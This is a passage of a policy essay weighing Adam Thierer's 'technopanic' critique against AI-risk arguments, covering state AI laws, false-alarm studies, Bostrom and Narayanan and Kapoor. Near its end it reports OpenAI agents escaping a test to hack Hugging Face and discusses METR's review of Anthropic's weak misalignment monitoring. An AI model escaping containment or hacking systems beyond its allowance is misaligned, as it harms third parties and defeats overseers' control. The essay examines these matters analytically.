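Weiss-Blatt and colleagues ask journalists to explain how AI systems work and to give less attention to the fringes of the debate. They advise readers to ask what motivates anyone who makes a sweeping forecast with complete certainty. They argue that officials should base policy on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones."

That last recommendation is stricter than Thierer's position in 2016, when he allowed that precaution might make sense against catastrophic and irreversible harms. Extinction will remain hypothetical until it is too late to prevent, so an official who followed the recommendation literally could never act against it.

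The primer also quotes Thierer's 2013 definition of a technopanic without its closing words, "especially by the young". The omission changes little, since he had already applied the term to privacy and cybersecurity. The difference in the kind of harm people fear matters more. When people worried about predators on MySpace, researchers could count crimes to check whether the fear was exaggerated. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so it is much harder to show whether someone has exaggerated that threat.

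People can also learn from a privacy breach and do better next time, which is the basis of Thierer's case for trial and error. The authors themselves call the reaction against AI "unprecedented", noting that nobody accused Mark Zuckerberg of wiping out humanity and that he did not warn of that himself. If they are right, earlier panics are a weaker guide to this one.

### The campaign against state laws

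Thierer's June 2024 testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee dealt more with regulation than with panic. He asked for a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes (Thierer, 2024). He also wanted Congress to override burdensome state rules and make federal agencies check how far existing law already covered AI. He predicted large gains in growth and medicine and warned that if "fear-based policies" held America back, "then China wins". This warning is a fear appeal in Walton's form, and its strength depends on how much a given rule would slow American companies and what China would do with the advantage.

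In May 2025 Thierer testified in favour of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which a House committee had just approved. He cited more than 1,000 AI bills introduced that year and argued that a student building an application in a dorm room could face hundreds of conflicting definitions and requirements. Under the moratorium, states could still enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products. He also cited an example of what Congress could do itself, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal measure against non-consensual deepfakes that the House had passed by 409 votes to 2.

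One of his precedents was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred states from imposing special taxes on internet access. Congress made the ban permanent in 2016. Supporters may see this as proof that the ban succeeded, but it also shows that a temporary learning period can become permanent.

Thierer's best political example was Colorado. Governor Jared Polis signed a broad AI law there in 2024 but complained that it would create a "complex compliance regime", and he later endorsed a federal moratorium. Legislators then voted to delay the law. Polis's doubts are good evidence that the law was hard to comply with, but they don't show that every state AI law is.

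The moratorium failed that summer. In September Thierer (2025) asked a House subcommittee to override state rules on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, while leaving states free to punish harmful uses. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety and security of these models. He said Congress could give them more authority and money, and could also consider federal transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules". This was more moderate than his position in 2024, when he had opposed new liability schemes. He also argued that state officials lack the classified intelligence needed to judge AI safety, which implies that some part of government should judge it.

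### The alarm of 2026

The primer had predicted that the doomsaying would fade, as in Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro's "tech panic cycle", in which fear rises, peaks and declines as people become familiar with a technology. *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), had urged legislators to pause new laws aimed at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage, while the other side in the debate wanted a pause on training models.

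At first, events matched the prediction. At the end of 2024 Weiss-Blatt reported, in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), that AI panic had peaked and then fallen. But the fear returned, even though people were now familiar with AI. Barrett's *Making Sense of AI Dread* (2026) describes neighbours in New Jersey asking their congresswoman in September 2026 about self-improving machines taking over the world. In July, swarms of autonomous agents made by OpenAI had hacked into another company's systems. In September Anthropic reported that criminals and state-backed groups were using its models to design bombs and pathogens, and a former employee warned that the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. The former employee's warning was a forecast, but the hacking and the misuse of Anthropic's models were reported as having already happened.

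Thierer held to his earlier position in three pieces for the R Street Institute. In July, he disputed forecasts of mass unemployment in *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t*, arguing that AI would create even more jobs than computers had. In late September, he and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked a proposed ban on superintelligence in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) and warned of "a new age of AI radicalism". After the November elections, he predicted in *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that a Democratic Congress would leave the states to extend a "patchwork of fear-based red tape" over chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms.

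Other writers now use a similar frame. Lind (2026) is titled *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, places fear of AI in a series of mistaken panics that includes predictions of famine in the 1960s. James Pethokoukis has also treated fear of AI as a panic. In 2024, Thierer cited his warning about getting AI regulation wrong.

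### Three measures on Thierer's scale

Three current measures can be compared using Thierer's 2013 range of responses, which runs from prohibition to adaptation. The placements below apply his definitions but are not his own.

| Measure | Place on the range | Thierer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition, with a pause that leads to anticipatory regulation | Opposes it |
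| Federal approval before release | Anticipatory regulation | Opposed licensing systems in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly resiliency, through compulsory disclosure | Wants Congress to override state frontier rules, but is open to federal transparency rules |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first measure in late September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent systems and a pause on advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. The bill would cover any system able to overthrow the government or disempower humanity, and any that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. That second definition is very wide. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent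 AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said it might already qualify as artificial general intelligence.

In the R Street Institute article, Thierer and Thielman object to prison terms of up to 20 years, a new cabinet department and the threat to a projected $10.3 trillion of investment. They also see a contradiction between restricting AI and Sanders's earlier plan to fund public programmes from AI profits, and suggest that the real aim may be government control. But it is consistent to forbid the most dangerous systems and share the profits from the rest. Since Thierer accepts prohibition for uranium, the main question is whether superintelligence should be treated the same way. The ban's drawbacks matter, but they are not enough to settle that question.

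The second measure is a bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. According to Reason (2025), it would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. This is anticipatory regulation as the 2013 article uses the term, and the article gives licences as an example. Thierer's opposition to licensing in 2024 is consistent with that article, but his support in 2025 for federal oversight of frontier models leaves some room for testing that doesn't give the government power to block deployment.

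SB 53 is the hardest to classify because it has features of both anticipatory regulation and resiliency. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Like anticipatory regulation, it applies before anyone has shown harm, but it does not require developers to get permission to release a model. It mainly gives people information. In his article, Thierer treats transparency as a form of resiliency and generally prefers disclosure to stricter rules.

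Even so, less than two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, Thierer asked Congress to override all state regulation of frontier models. He argued that such rules impose costs on the whole country that outweigh any local benefit. His 2013 scale ranks rules by how far they restrict people, regardless of which government makes them. A state disclosure rule and an identical federal one would have the same place on the scale, but Thierer would override the state rule and consider the federal one.

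## Where critics disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Do past false alarms make the present one unlikely?

Thierer's best argument from history is that people have raised much the same alarm about one medium after another, and later generations have usually found it absurd. The psychologist Amy Orben gives this argument considerable support in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She notes that in 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston judged more than half of the children she had studied to be severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Critics in the eighteenth century had worried about addiction to novels. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

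Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, often because they assume that it will change society and that society cannot control it. Politicians respond to the worry by asking scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory from the last technology to build on, so they start over with the crudest question, whether the new technology harms children in general. Before they get much further, another technology arrives and attention moves to it.

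This is close to Thierer's fear cycle, and it supports his guess that new fears displace old ones. But if panics usually end that way, a panic's fading is weak evidence that it was mistaken. Orben calls the precautionary principle "very extreme", yet she thinks somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology. By the time researchers have measured the harm, people may depend on the technology too heavily to change it easily, a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Orben suggests early, provisional rules that officials monitor and correct. According to the University of Cambridge, she and another researcher have since argued in *Science* that research on digital harms, including those of AI, moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account.

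Thierer's list of panics has another weakness. He chose alarms that had already collapsed, and a list of acquitted defendants cannot tell anyone how many defendants are guilty. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, checked a list of that kind. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, advocacy groups and think tanks, and they collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk had not existed. Adding up the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

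| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, asbestos in schools |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

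Aaron Wildavsky, whose defence of trial and error Thierer adopted, was one source for the claims about alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1995 work of his among the sources that treat acid rain and global warming as cases of over-regulation. They classify both as real risks, so people who compile lists of false alarms evidently sometimes include real risks by mistake.

But four in 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the cases came from critics' complaints rather than a sample of all regulations, and more than a third of them remain undecided. The definition would also exclude alarms that led to no rule, such as the MySpace scare and the 2011 water-pump story, although Thierer was writing about mistaken fears as well as mistaken laws.

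In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox criticised an earlier version of the study on different grounds. He objected that Hansen and his coauthors had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they had, for instance, treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causal. If Cox is right, some of the 28 "real" risks belong among the undecided cases, and there may be more than four false alarms.

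Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. Their study cannot show this, because they did not assemble a comparable sample of ignored warnings. Most of the other cases in the Agency's reports are ignored warnings that the editors chose, which repeats Thierer's selection problem in reverse. A defender of Thierer can add that all 88 cases concern health or the environment and provide little evidence about information technology. Hansen and Tickner found few parallels even among their four false alarms and concluded that each risk is unique, which is a good reason not to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe from past alarms about either saccharin or MySpace.

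The swine flu case shows why counting false alarms is not enough. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killing one. The strain resembled the virus of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, so the precaution probably killed some of them. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many lives were at stake.

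Suppose that one alarm in 20 is true, that nobody can tell in advance which one, and that a precaution always prevents the harm when the alarm is true. Acting on all 20 alarms means paying for 20 precautions to prevent one harm, which is worthwhile only if the harm would cost more than the 20 precautions combined. If each precaution costs $1 billion, the harm would have to cost more than $20 billion, or more than $40 billion if the precaution works only half the time.

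On these assumptions, 19 false alarms out of 20 make precaution harder to justify but do not rule it out. But the calculation becomes unreliable when the harm is extinction, because anyone can then justify almost any measure by naming a large enough disaster. Precautions may also cause disasters, as Sunstein warned and as happened on a small scale with the vaccine. Nobody knows whether the chance that the alarm over AI is justified is one in 20, one in two or one in a million, and the record of other technologies cannot be used to work it out.

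### Can people learn from a failure they cannot undo?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave the standard argument that trial and error fails for the worst dangers. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, so there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He concluded that people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

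Bostrom also thought that people's habits and institutions were poor guides to existential risk, because they had developed through experience of accidents, epidemics and wars, which left survivors who could learn. Since nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, people may find it hard to take one seriously enough. Thierer stresses the dangers that people overrate, but some people can underrate a danger while others overrate it.

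One of Bostrom's own examples is a false alarm. Before the first atomic test, some of the people building the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people can only act on the knowledge they have. A sensible response was to do the calculation before the test, a much smaller step than abandoning the bomb project.

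Bostrom's argument shows what follows if a technology could end humanity, but not that AI could. In his paragraph on superintelligence, he writes that people might give such a machine the wrong goals and that it might then destroy them, "assuming" that its intellectual advantage gave it the power to do so. Much of the later dispute is about that assumption. The argument also doesn't show that trial and error is useless for AI, since people may learn from smaller failures first. His point about trial and error applies in full only if the first serious failure ends humanity.

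In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as firms built products and people reorganised their work. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and they reject scenarios in which it suddenly becomes vastly more capable. They recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, and think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

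*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This matters because attackers do not have to wait for a whole economy to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point about attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate their forecast about jobs from their argument about misuse, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

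They wrote that essay in reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) by the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson largely agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a comparison to nuclear weapons, which is relevant to Thierer's uranium exception. Controls on those weapons have been at least partly enforceable, they argue, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar bottleneck for AI, because the basic techniques are public and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities out of everyone's hands would have to restrict more and more research, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat the effort.

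Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen the things an attacker would target. When computer worms first spread online, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

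Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect resilience to develop by itself. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the two call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Narayanan sounded more optimistic in a slide presentation on their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, where he summed up preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." Their version of resilience is more demanding than Thierer's. He emphasised education, labels and parental controls, while they want legislation, public money and early-warning systems.

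Resilience of this kind avoids Bostrom's objection to learning from errors, because it does not depend on a disaster happening first. But it can only help if it keeps the damage below the point of no recovery, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes its explicit aim. The paper also wants resilience to help society survive its own emergency measures. Officials facing an AI system out of control might need to shut down critical infrastructure, and they would be more willing to do so if hospitals and food supplies could cope. On this view resilience makes drastic action more feasible, whereas Thierer, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly present resilience as a substitute for it.

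### Who gains from alarm?

Some of the most serious warnings about AI now come from people who sell it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed a slowdown.

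Barrett calls this a "misdirection play". He argues that when executives talk about an inevitable catastrophe and demand worldwide rules, they distract people from the harm their products already do and from the safeguards their companies could adopt tomorrow. He also argues that if Amodei thinks the industry should slow down, he should slow down Anthropic. Amodei could reply that a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead to less careful rivals, so his decision not to do it does not prove that he is insincere.

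Barrett's suspicion closely resembles the 2024 primer's accusation that companies marketed their products through fear. But he reaches the opposite conclusion about policy, since he wants companies to adopt stricter tests and Congress to write binding rules. Doubts about executives' motives therefore do not specifically support Thierer's case against regulation.

In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the technology commentator Andrew Sharp accepts that many of the people giving warnings are sincere, but he thinks they live in an echo chamber. He points out that in 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers considered the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The GPT-2 warning is a more relevant false alarm than MySpace, because some of the same people were judging the same technology. It gives readers a reason to discount Amodei's unsupported forecasts, but not a test result that other people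 can repeat.

The marketing explanation fits less well when people resign from these companies and accuse them of acting irresponsibly, since that does not advertise the companies' products. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

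A resignation is good evidence that a person is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people also give up careers for mistaken beliefs. Insiders may have seen something that outsiders have not, but then the evidence to assess is what they saw. Likewise, a warning isn't false just because the person giving it has something to gain. If a man who sells electrical repairs warns a householder that her wiring is unsafe, she has a reason to get a second opinion, but she can't infer from his interest in the sale whether the wiring is safe.

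Motives matter most when nobody can check a claim and listeners have to decide how far to trust the speaker. Even then, listeners should consider the motives of both sides. Hansen and Tickner report that some regulated companies deliberately recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence of harm. AI companies have a similar incentive to reassure people.

### What recent tests found

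Thierer thought in 2013 that officials and journalists exaggerated the danger of cyberattacks, and the evidence of the time largely supported him. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show how a real attack would end. It also does not prove that people who warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" in 2011 were right, because they were describing the dangers of their own time. But Thierer had objected that no past attack had come close to such a disaster, and that objection is weaker once machines can do work that used to need skilled intruders.

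An incident also occurred outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Sharp says that the damage was very limited and that reports from safety organisations were arguably too dramatic. He may be right about the damage, but trial and error requires people to learn from small failures like this one.

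The evidence from biology favours the sceptics so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot cannot easily supply. The trial is better evidence than a test in which a model only answers written questions, because the participants had to do the laboratory work.

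The trial has limits that matter for policy. The researchers used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available, and they studied novices, so the result does not show how much a trained biologist would gain. Finding no significant difference also does not rule out a small effect. Still, it took this experiment to show that anyone who claimed the chatbots of 2025 could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker was exaggerating.

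METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the more general fear that AI systems might act against their makers' intentions. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. The review is about as close as the debate has come to the "disinterested analysis" that the definition of threat inflation requires, and it is evidence against the claim that Anthropic's models already pose a high risk of catastrophe.

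METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and not because Anthropic had aligned them well or guarded against them effectively. That reason will weaken as the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.
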